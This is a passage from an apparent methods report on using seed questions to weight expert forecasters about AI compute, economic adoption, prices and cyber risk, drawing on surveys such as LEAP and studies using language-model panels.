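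This is enough to change a score. If the first method puts the cost of a run at $50 million, the second will typically put it at about $100 million. Only the first figure falls within the superforecasters' range of $10 million to $70 million.

The estimator must also decide which costs to include. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* counts only the compute for the final training run. Cotra guessed that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, could cost two to ten times as much as that run.

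An analyst can reduce this problem by naming the estimator and the method in the question, much as one names a benchmark's harness. But the question then partly tests familiarity with that estimator's habits. Where the target allows it, it is better to ask about the number of operations in the training run instead of its cost in dollars. Epoch AI remarks that developers publish even less about cost than about compute. Neither quantity is public for most leading models, but the number of operations at least does not depend on whether a company rents its chips.

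### What shipments, power and training compute test

The calculation draws on three skills, which need not belong to the same person. Chip engineering covers speed, arithmetic precision and utilisation. Supply-chain and capital-spending analysis covers how many chips companies can get, where they can install them and what they will pay. The third skill is knowing how a particular estimator turns incomplete information into a published number. Someone called a "hardware analyst" could be strong in any of the three.

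An example of a shipment seed for 2026 is "How many AI chips will Nvidia ship in the last quarter of the year, according to a named market-research firm?" This mainly tests supply-chain analysis of orders, memory supplies, factory capacity and export rules. A chip engineer would have an edge only if a design fault threatened to delay production. Because the answer is the firm's estimate, it would also help to know how the firm has counted shipments before.

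A seed question about power could be how many megawatts the largest AI data centre will be able to draw on 31 December 2026. Forecasting this takes knowledge of construction, grid connections and company budgets, so someone who follows electricity projects might do better than a semiconductor specialist. The question has to specify whether cooling and half-finished buildings count.

For training compute, the analyst could ask how many operations Epoch AI will estimate, by the end of January 2027, for the largest training run of any model released in 2026. Chip engineering matters more here, since an estimator may have to work from the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. The estimator's own rules also matter more, as does what an AI company plans to do with its chips, which none of the three skills covers.

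The 51 million chip-hours above show why. Over 90 days they would occupy about 23,600 chips. At an assumed one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, these would draw about 24 megawatts. Someone who knew that a company was opening a 240-megawatt site could work out that the site could support a run ten times as large in the same 90 days. But the company might split the site among many smaller experiments or use it to serve customers. Staff at AI companies would know more about this than most hardware analysts, and some would know the answer.

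The outcomes of the three seeds are also correlated, because a delay to one generation of chips would reduce shipments, leave data centres partly empty and postpone the largest runs.

### Levels and growth rates

A seed question about one year's spending may also test the wrong quantity for a long-range target. Hadshar entered the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses trends in computing, algorithms and investment to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI here means that world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median arrival year was 2036 with Epoch AI's default inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs.

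The biggest cause of these differences was the growth rate of spending, and Hadshar notes that the starting level hardly affected the result. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' answers implied 6% to 20%. Epoch AI used rates of 34% to 91%, based on past trends. At the superforecasters' median rate, spending doubles every 8.4 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. At Epoch AI's rates, it would rise from $61 million in 2023 to $300 million between 2025 and about 2028.

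An expert who knows what GPT-4 cost could thus score well on the 2024 level and still assume growth so slow that her answer about 2050 is much too low. To test her view of growth, the analyst can ask for the same quantity at two dates, say six and eighteen months ahead, and score the ratio between them. This takes longer, and accuracy over such a short period is weak evidence of accuracy about the 2040s, but the ratio at least corresponds to the input that matters in the model.

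### Whether hardware analysts do better

These forecasts give no evidence that hardware analysts do better on compute seeds. According to Hadshar, the tournament's analysis grouped experts by their knowledge of AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, so chip and data-centre specialists had no group of their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how accurate different types of forecaster are on near-term questions, but lists only machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

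Such specialists may know something useful. Cotra considered her hardware-price forecasts the least robust part of her model and wrote that "talking to a hardware expert could easily change my mind". She understood that people in the semiconductor industry regularly wrote detailed forecasts of cost and efficiency, but she had not read any. Detailed forecasts can still be inaccurate, and one tournament team cited an industry roadmap of this kind, *More Moore*, as a reason to expect prices to fall more slowly. On the price question for 2024, the superforecasters already expected too slow a fall, so the roadmap supported a change in the wrong direction.

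Hardware analysts are probably most useful on questions about shipments and power, because their job is to follow the relevant orders and building sites. They are less useful on training compute and least useful on the cost of a run, because a company's plans and an estimator's accounting can matter more than their knowledge of chips. A panel that scored them only on training costs could easily conclude that they had little to contribute overall.

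## Price and adoption questions: panels that include economists

Economists, like hardware analysts, had no group of their own in the 2022 tournament, but two later studies separate them from other professions. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey that collected the forecasts of time horizons and coding scores described earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

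Fifty-four of the economists are professors. The organisers sort people by their current main job, so a much-cited computer scientist who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. A label like "economist" therefore reflects where somebody works and is only a rough guide to their expertise.

The other study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) finished it, some of whom the organisers later excluded. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region, which hardly changed the results.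 But people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may think differently about AI from those who declined, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

### How far the professions differ

After LEAP's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on each forecast that pointed clearly towards faster or slower progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the same people answered many related questions and one unusual group of recruits could produce several significant results at once. The Institute reports finding no support for the popular view that economists are sceptical and AI company staff are optimistic.

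The professions may still differ somewhat. One LEAP question asks what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. With that much spread and about 60 people in each profession, a standard test would detect a difference of roughly six percentage points between two professions only half the time.

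Some gaps between experts and superforecasters are larger. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters gave the higher forecast for drugs, expecting AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

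Karger and colleagues asked about the economy in more detail. Participants gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. The group medians were as follows, with industry and policy staff pooled as "AI experts":

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
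| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly US growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI in 2050, if progress is rapid | 62% | 60% | 33% |

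For growth in this decade, the median forecast is the same whether an analyst gives economists all the weight or none. The choice matters much more for the 2040s under rapid progress. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. Forecasters from different professions therefore disagree most on a target for which no seed question can test them directly.

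The economists in the later survey expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030, while LEAP's experts expected 18%. They also expected AI to use 4% of US electricity, compared with 7% in LEAP. If LEAP's economists answered much like the rest of their panel, as the comparisons suggest, the two groups of economists disagreed with each other more than LEAP's economists disagreed with its computer scientists. Recruitment, timing or how each survey presented its questions could explain this.

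### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues also tried to find out whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about its effects. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled these distributions, and divided the variance of the pooled forecast into parts. Some of the variance arises within a scenario and some from differences between scenarios. In both cases, part comes from each person's own uncertainty and part from disagreement between people. For growth in 2025–2029, economists' answers gave:

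| Source of variance | Each person's uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The 16.1% comes from economists expecting different growth from the same level of AI. Disagreement about how likely that level is contributes only 0.3%. For the share of adults working or seeking work in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that disagreement is mostly about economics, contrary to an argument Cunningham made in 2025.

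The method may overstate this for two reasons. First, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two people may imagine different machines when they read the same scenario. Second, the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Leaving rapid progress aside, one gives slow progress a 20% chance and the other 70%. Their forecasts for the merged scenario are 2.48% and 2.18%. The method counts this gap as disagreement about economics, though they disagree only about AI. But the gap is only 0.3 points, while the standard deviation of economists' growth forecasts within a scenario is about 0.6 points, so the main result probably holds.

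An analyst has a reason to include adoption seeds when a panel of economists is forecasting growth. Benchmark seeds mostly test the economists' views on how capable AI will become, which account for little of their disagreement. Questions about how quickly firms take up existing AI are closer to what they disagree about.

The survey also has some evidence that economic knowledge and skill with probabilities are different. An economist who thinks rapid progress is fairly likely, and gives a wide range for growth if it happens, cannot consistently give a very narrow range for growth overall. Depending on the question, Karger and colleagues excluded 11% to 21% of economists' fitted forecasts because of inconsistencies like this. Superforecasters tended to have fewer inconsistencies. Some of them may come from the researchers' fitted curves, but the difference between the groups matches the earlier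 worry about practice with probabilities.

### Similar forecasts can have different accuracy

No published results seem to show which profession is more accurate on price and adoption questions. When LEAP launched, the Forecasting Research Institute promised to compare the professions' accuracy as questions resolved, and several were due to resolve by the end of 2025. In its report on the November and December 2025 survey, the institute was still looking forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters. Its report on the April and May 2026 survey compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but not professions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on the 2022 tournament, does not separate professions either.

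People with the same medians can have very different statistical accuracy, so the small differences in LEAP forecasts do not settle the matter. LEAP usually asks for quantiles at 25%, 50% and 75%, which create four bins that should each contain a quarter of the true values. Suppose two experts give identical medians on twelve seeds, and six true values fall on each side of those medians. One expert's ranges are wide enough that three values fall in each bin, so her statistical accuracy is 1. The other's ranges are narrower, which makes his counts 5, 1, 1 and 5 and his accuracy 0.12. She would get eight times his weight if their information scores were equal, and still four times his weight if his information score were twice hers.

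Two professions could have different median forecasts and still be equally accurate, for example if economists underestimated adoption by as much as AI company staff overestimated it.

### An adoption seed on firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI. In late 2025, about 10% reported using it to produce goods or services. In November, the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and about 18% reported using it. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

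Suppose that in October 2025 an analyst had asked a panel what percentage of US firms the Bureau would report as using AI at the end of the year. An economist on the panel, who has followed the survey for two years and knows that firms change slowly, gives low, middle and high estimates of 9%, 10.5% and 13%. A management consultant who has never looked at the survey, but whose clients all talk about AI, gives 6%, 20% and 45%. The published figure is 18%, which is within the consultant's range but well above the economist's.

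Her median would have been almost exactly right under the old wording. She understood how fast firms were adopting AI and missed only because she did not know the Bureau was changing its question. A colleague at the Bureau with no particular view of the economy could have done better than both of them.

If the economist's ten seeds would otherwise have fallen 1, 4, 4, 1, one miss like this moves a seed from the third bin to the fourth and cuts her accuracy from 0.83 to 0.31. An analyst might also have used the same survey for seeds about large firms and about one industry. If the new wording pushed all three answers above her ranges, the Classical Model would count three separate failures of judgement, although a single change in the questionnaire caused them all. Her counts would become 1, 4, 1, 4 and her accuracy would fall to 0.003, which would probably remove her from the weighted panel.

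The remedy is to include the survey's exact wording and earlier results in the seed question, as with a benchmark's harness and past records. But when the new wording has only one or two results, there is little trend to extend, and a careful forecaster should give a wide range.

### Uncertain baselines and incomplete series

LEAP already gives participants background data and detailed resolution rules, but these did not prevent a similar problem. On the work-hours question, panelists saw a 2% baseline from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so Murphy and colleagues adopted the midpoint, 4.1%, for November 2024. Karger and colleagues give 3.35% for 2024. A panelist who answered 18% for 2030 was forecasting a ninefold rise from the baseline she saw, but in the published comparison, that forecast appears as a rise of just over fourfold.

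If the 2024 value had been a seed, an expert who answered 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.5% would have been right if the true value was 2% or 3.35%, but wrong if it was 4.1%. A question whose answer is this uncertain is a poor test of any expert. Murphy and colleagues dropped another adoption question, on AI use during school lessons, because many participants misunderstood it.

Investment data can be just as confusing. Our World in Data, a statistics website, put global private investment in AI at $130 billion in 2024, and LEAP's median expert expected its figure to reach $260 billion by 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, the series may leave out investment by publicly traded companies and spending on data centres. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that capital spending by just five large technology companies came to $448 billion in 2025. An industry analyst thinking of that spending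 might find the $260 billion forecast absurdly low, and could give an answer several times too high despite knowing the industry thoroughly.

Even the organisers of a survey can misread its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030, so the 23% was an expected share of votes. The Institute corrected the announcement after readers pointed this out.

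### A price seed with several possible answers

A question about the price of AI can be even harder to define precisely. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the price per token of models reaching a given level of performance falls about 50-fold a year. The cost of achieving a given benchmark performance, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses, is estimated to fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

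Both could be right. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, at a cost of one cent. A year later, an equally capable model charges $0.20 per million tokens but uses 7,000 tokens because it reasons at greater length, so its solution costs 0.14 cents. The price per token has fallen 50-fold, but the cost of a solution has fallen only about sevenfold. Over three years, a fivefold yearly fall divides the price by 125, while a 50-fold yearly fall divides it by 125,000.

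If a seed question asks only how many times cheaper AI will become over the next year, competent people may interpret it differently. An economist would probably think of a price index, which tracks the cost of a service of constant quality. The estimates of 5 to 10 times are closest to such an index, although a proper one would also reflect what customers buy.

An industry analyst who compares companies' price lists would more naturally think in dollars per million tokens. Her figure may be near 50 if she compares models with similar performance, but she may see a much smaller fall if she follows only each company's best model, because a company can charge about as much for a better model as for the previous one.

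A developer who buys access to a model to run her own product would look at her cost per completed task, including the cost of failed attempts. She may keep switching to the newest model because her customers expect better results. Her costs might then fall by half, or not at all.

The choice of price measure can determine which panelist looks like the expert on prices. Suppose the economist's low, middle and high estimates are 4, 7 and 15, the industry analyst's are 15, 45 and 150, and the developer's are 1, 2 and 5. If the study uses the cost of a given level of performance and the correct answer is 7, only the economist's range contains it. If the study uses the price per token and the correct answer is 50, only the industry analyst's range contains it.

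He should therefore choose the measure that matters for the target and explain it to everyone. If the target is when firms will find it worthwhile to automate a job, the cost of a finished task matters most, and the seed should specify the task, the required quality and whether failed attempts count. If the target is AI companies' revenue, the price per token and the number of tokens customers buy matter more.

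### What price and adoption seeds reward

Without the Census wording, the Census question mainly tests whether panellists know a data series, and the vague price question tests whether they happen to share the analyst's definition. Knowing economics gives no advantage on either question, and an economist who specialises in trade or taxation may know less about either series than a journalist who covers AI.

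Once the definitions are settled, short-range price questions mostly test how closely someone follows the market. Someone who follows product launches will know which company is about to cut its prices. A LEAP question about company valuations probably tests the same thing. The leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the figure would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The outcome will depend heavily on investors' mood and on which companies raise money that year.

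Economic reasoning should matter more where the answer depends on how firms respond to a change. Another LEAP question is what share of new hires at 15 top technology companies will have a year of experience or less. The share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had fallen to about 7% by the survey in late 2025. A forecaster must judge how much of the fall came from AI and how much from a weak market for technology workers, which could recover. Labour economists study this kind of problem, though a recruiter at one of the companies might know more about next year's figure.

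Over a few months, adoption may change so little that extending the trend works well, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Seed questions over such a short period would barely test an economist's understanding of why firms adopt new technology slowly. A better test would give every forecaster the past data and ask for the change over one or two years under a fixed wording, or for the difference between large and small firms. Economists may well do better on such questions, but neither LEAP nor the economic-effects survey has yet published the scores needed to check.

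## AI and cybersecurity studies that tested or trained their experts

LEAP can compare forecasting accuracy across professions only as its questions resolve. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee of Auburn University tried to judge forecasting skill within a survey by adding four seed questions to it (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They surveyed people attending two AI conferences in Stockholm and one in Prague, and dropped seven with jobs in fields such as sales and journalism, which left 157 experts.

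The target questions asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. Respondents gave the number of years until they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The seed questions asked for probabilities of nearer events:

- whether Level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, would be available by the end of 2019
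- whether Level 5 vehicles, which need no driver anywhere, would be available by the end of 2021
- a question about the quality of milestones at DeepMind
- in Stockholm, whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague, whether anyone would use deepfakes to influence the coming American elections

### What absolute certainty predicted

Some deadlines had not yet passed when the researchers analysed the answers, so they could not score all of them. They used a substitute they call naïve calibration. It assumes that nobody without inside information can be certain about a future event, so an answer of 0% or 100% must be a mistake. Forty-one of the 157 experts gave at least one such answer.

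This flag did not predict when people expected AI to reach any of the levels, but it did predict the gap between their 10% and 90% answers for the two scenarios in which AI can do 99% of tasks, one with a single system and one with many narrow systems. The paper does not state which group the researchers coded as 1. If it was the flagged group, these people gave ranges about 84% wider for the single system and 66% wider for the narrow systems, other things being equal. Overconfident people would be expected to give narrower ranges. Perhaps some respondents tend to give extreme answers, such as 0% to one question and 500 years to another.

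The evidence is weak in any case. The researchers ran ten tests of the flag, and two were significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least two would be significant by chance about 9% of the time. Their table of explained variance also lists identical figures for both 99% scenarios before the flag is added, which looks like a copying error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result inconclusive and recommend a more carefully designed experiment.

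Anyone with the original answers could now score some of the questions properly. The Level 5 question is the easiest to score because no such vehicle was available by the end of 2021. The Level 4 answer depends on whether the few driverless taxi rides then offered in Arizona count as "available". OpenAI's Dota 2 system lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019, so the answer to that question depends on its exact deadline. The other two are harder to score because someone would have to judge the quality of a milestone or the purpose of a video.

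The Level 5 question also shows a flaw in the flag. An answer of 0% would get a perfect score under any ordinary scoring rule, but the flag marks it as a mistake. An answer of 40% would score much worse but would not be flagged.

Even with complete scores, these seeds would fit the targets poorly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose milestones that could plausibly occur within three years so that they could check them soon. Specialists in self-driving cars have an advantage on two of the four, but this is little evidence that they can forecast when AI will be able to do 99% of paid tasks. The fourth question also differed by city, so the two groups that disagreed most answered different seeds. The conference a person attended was the most consistent predictor of their forecasts. Other things being equal, people in Prague expected a single system that can do 99% of tasks in less than half as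 many years as people elsewhere.

### Cyber-risk panels that trained without scoring

In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imagined AI model could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The experts estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to this model would successfully develop and deploy malware. By repeating the question with harder tasks, the researchers could translate a benchmark score into an estimate of risk.

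Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the estimates of the pilot's two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. This is a large difference, given that both panels started from a probability of 25% without AI. Scores on seed questions might have given a reason to trust one panel more than the other.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a whole attack, in which a criminal gang breaks into a small company, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then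 discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again.

These estimates draw on at least three kinds of knowledge. The last column gives invented examples of seeds that could test them:

| Estimate | Knowledge needed | Possible seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gangs, and attacks per gang each year | Attacker behaviour | Ransomware victims that a named firm will count next quarter |
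| Chance that each step of the attack succeeds | Model capability and company defences | A new model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks |
| Damage per attack | Economic loss | Average ransom in a named insurer's next report |

The same nine people estimated all ten factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that estimating one factor helps an expert estimate the others. They also want experts who know both AI and the field at risk, but admit that there may be few such people. Even someone who knows how to break into a network and what a language model can do may have little idea how much companies lose to attacks.

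The methodology paper mentions "simple calibration exercises", forecasting advice, and superforecasters who question the experts' reasoning. It explains that specialists may have little practice with probabilities. The exercises were training and did not affect how much weight each expert received. When the researchers combined the answers, they sampled the experts uniformly, which amounts to weighting them equally.

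Training could still make later seed scores more useful, because once all the experts have practised stating probabilities, differences in their scores are more likely to come from knowledge of the subject. Ten seeds would have added only 20% to the 50 estimates each expert already had to make, although ten for each of the three kinds of knowledge in the table would have added 60%.

Equal weights are risky here because the factors multiply and some have no upper limit. Suppose eight experts' answers imply yearly losses of $100 million and the ninth's imply $10 billion. With equal weights, the average is $1.2 billion, twelve times what most of the panel expects. If poor seed scores cut the ninth expert's weight to 2%, the average would be about $300 million. The real panel's answers showed a similar pattern. Murray and colleagues report far more disagreement about quantities than about probabilities,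 and the average total loss was above the middle half of their simulated results.

They looked for a sign of which experts knew the limits of their knowledge. For each expert, they measured the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the panel's average. They reasoned that an expert far from everyone else should be less sure, so a high correlation is good. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They warn that this does not measure calibration against the truth, because the whole panel could be wrong. It would also be a bad basis for weighting the experts, because an expert who was confidently right while the others were wrong would score poorly.

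The methodology paper describes something closer to a seed test. The researchers changed three of twelve probabilities for an attack without AI, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all twelve to one cybersecurity reviewer. He knew that some values might be false. The researchers had raised the estimate from 50% to 85% for the step in which the attackers run their own code on the victim's machines, and he suggested 60%. His objections to the other two changed values were also in the right direction.

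This is encouraging about the review process, but the "right" answers were the researchers' own estimates, which they say rest on weak sources for all three steps. The published log covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show how often he objected to unaltered values. He was also just one reviewer, and he reviewed the baseline, while the panel's task was to estimate the effect of AI.

Murray and colleagues say real outcomes are lacking because data on harm caused with AI is scarce. AI models and attack statistics keep changing, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability. The researchers hope to register predictions in advance for experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. Such predictions would make good seeds for the middle row of the table, but they would not test knowledge of how many gangs there are or what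 victims lose.

### Weights from general security questions

Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, used seed scores to set their experts' weights. Their method estimates a company's risk from attacks on itself and its suppliers. A monitoring system scans the companies' networks for signs such as infected devices, and experts estimate the probability that a given sign means a seriously harmful attack.

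The researchers first asked security experts several general questions, such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the last year. The experts answered with a range and a median, and the researchers used the Classical Model to turn these answers into weights. They then applied the weights to targets such as the probability of a harmful attack through infected devices when the scan had found no such devices.

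These weights could change the pooled answer a lot. If one expert puts that probability at 5% and another at 20%, equal weights give 12.5%. The answer would be 8% if the first expert had 80% of the weight, and 17% if the second did. The pooled answer is also the starting point of the formula that converts every later scan into a risk.

But the ransomware question mostly tests whether an expert reads threat reports and knows how their publishers decide what counts as a new type. Someone who investigates break-ins for a living might not know the number but still have a much better sense of how often a clean scan misses an attack. The seeds also test whether an expert gives sensible ranges for a count, while the targets require a single probability.

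Redondo and colleagues used expert judgement because companies are reluctant to release data on serious attacks, fearing damage to their reputations. This secrecy probably also explains why the seed questions were general. It would be better to show the experts old scans from a hundred unnamed companies and ask how many of those companies suffered a harmful attack within a year of the scan. A monitoring firm with many clients might be able to write such questions if the clients reported their attacks to it.

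The method divides the estimates by specialty, so it doesn't use the ransomware question to weight estimates of financial loss. Security experts estimate the attack probabilities, while the company's own experts help estimate losses, such as the cost of an hour without a supplier's service. However, the paper describes no separate seed questions for the company's experts, so their loss estimates go untested. It also doesn't report the number of seed questions or any expert's score, and its worked example uses simulated data, so readers can't tell whether the weights improved the estimates.

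### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with language models. For each panel, they told five copies of a model to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They wanted a cheaper and faster form of the Delphi method, in which panellists estimate, see a summary of one another's reasoning and estimate again.

The researchers used the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks as ground truth. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Estimates from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

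Most of this success came from knowing the agents' names. With the names of agents and benchmark hidden, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A negative value is expected here because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest. On BountyBench, which covers finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, the correlation was at least 0.95 overall but only about 0.71 within each type of task. The overall figure is higher partly because it also reflects knowing which type is easiest.

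Lorenz and Fritz call these success rates "verifiable proxies" and acknowledge that they offer only partial validation, because nobody can directly observe the real targets, which are the probabilities and quantities from the 2025 cyber studies. They argue that doing well on similar questions with known answers is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is a reliable estimator.

The proxy questions test only part of the expertise that the target questions require. They test knowledge of how capable different AI agents are, which helps in estimating the chance that a step of an attack succeeds, but not knowledge of how many criminals will take up AI or how much their victims will lose. The model panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the numbers of attackers and attacks. The humans may be wrong about those numbers too, but the proxy scores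 are no reason to prefer the models' estimates.

The models also disagreed with the humans about the size of ransoms, because most of the model panellists started from the wrong figure. The question concerned only victims who pay, but they multiplied the briefing's average payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays, and started from $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

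The proxy test also differs from the Classical Model in mainly rewarding accurate best guesses. The panellists' ranges contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but if they had been 90% ranges, most would have been too narrow. The researchers also weighted the panellists' answers equally instead of by their proxy results.

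Giving the models specialties made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates for the malware pilot changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by an average of 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1, whose estimates of risk were consistently higher, differed by 12.8. On the Cybench proxy, their average errors had been 4.5 and 4.9 points. Weights based on those errors would have been nearly equal, so they would not have helped in choosing between the two models' answers about malware.

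## Experiments on whether skill carries over between kinds of question

Researchers have tested students, software engineers and expert panels to see whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another, though not with questions about AI. Their results are easier to interpret if one separates an expert's knowledge of a subject, which keeps her errors small, from her skill at stating uncertainty, which makes the width of her ranges match the size of her errors.

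Suppose a hardware analyst answers ten percentage seeds in her own field, giving ranges whose width suits the size of her errors. The correct answers fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four bins, so her accuracy score is 0.83. Her typical quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give her an information score of about 1.1, and multiplying the two scores gives 0.91. She then answers ten seeds about the adoption of AI, where her errors are usually twice as large.

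If she realises that she knows less and doubles the width of her ranges, her accuracy stays at 0.83 and her information falls to 0.55, for a product of 0.46, half her usual score. If she keeps her usual ranges and her errors follow a normal distribution, her 90% ranges will contain only about 59% of the answers. Her ten seeds will then fall roughly 2, 3, 3, 2, giving an accuracy of 0.10 and a product of 0.11, almost nine-tenths below her usual score.

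### Overconfidence on two unrelated tests

In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) asked whether a court could judge a witness's confidence by testing her on something else. They gave 117 psychology students 46 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Two to seven days later, the students answered 46 more questions, this time about two people who had spoken to their class, such as what colour shirt a speaker wore. The students also gave the probability that each answer was right.

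The students were overconfident on both tests. On general knowledge, their average confidence was 47%, but they got only 31% right. On the memory test, the figures were 74% and 55%. The number of correct answers on one test hardly predicted the number on the other (a correlation of 0.09). Overconfidence was more strongly correlated across the two tests, at 0.34. One would expect this if knowledge is specific to a subject but skill at stating uncertainty partly carries over.

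A repeat of the experiment with 96 people and a film clip gave less support for this. The correlation for overconfidence fell to 0.17, about the same as the 0.16 for correct answers. The correlation for a finer measure, which compares confidence with results at each confidence level, fell less, from 0.38 in the first experiment to 0.32 in the second.

Even the higher figures would be a weak basis for choosing experts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the less overconfident half on one test has a 61% chance of being in the less overconfident half on the other when the correlation is 0.34, and a 55% chance when it is 0.17. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

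Some of what carried over may also have been habit. Average confidence was correlated between the tests, at 0.33 and 0.49, so some people may just use higher numbers than others. A similar habit would affect Classical Model scores, because someone who always gives narrow ranges will miss the true value too often on any subject she doesn't know extremely well.

### What training changes

If people who learn to state uncertainty on one subject can then do it on another, that would be better evidence of a general skill. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) describe training 36 people to give 90% ranges. The participants were graduate students, staff of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and members of a class on cost estimation in Australia.

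Fourteen of them answered four sets of 20 trivia questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. Twenty-nine answered three sets of ten questions about open-source software, such as how many person-years of work had gone into the office program LibreOffice. Seven people did both. After each set, the participants saw the right answers and discussed how to do better. The median results were:

| | Trivia, first set | Trivia, last set | Software, first set | Software, last set |
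| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges that caught the answer | 40% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Error, as a share of the answer | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Width of range, as a share of the answer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

At the start, the participants did much worse on software than on trivia, with narrower ranges and errors almost twice as large. The software questions may have been harder, and most participants said they had only mixed familiarity with the systems. But working in a field can also make people feel that they ought to know the answer.

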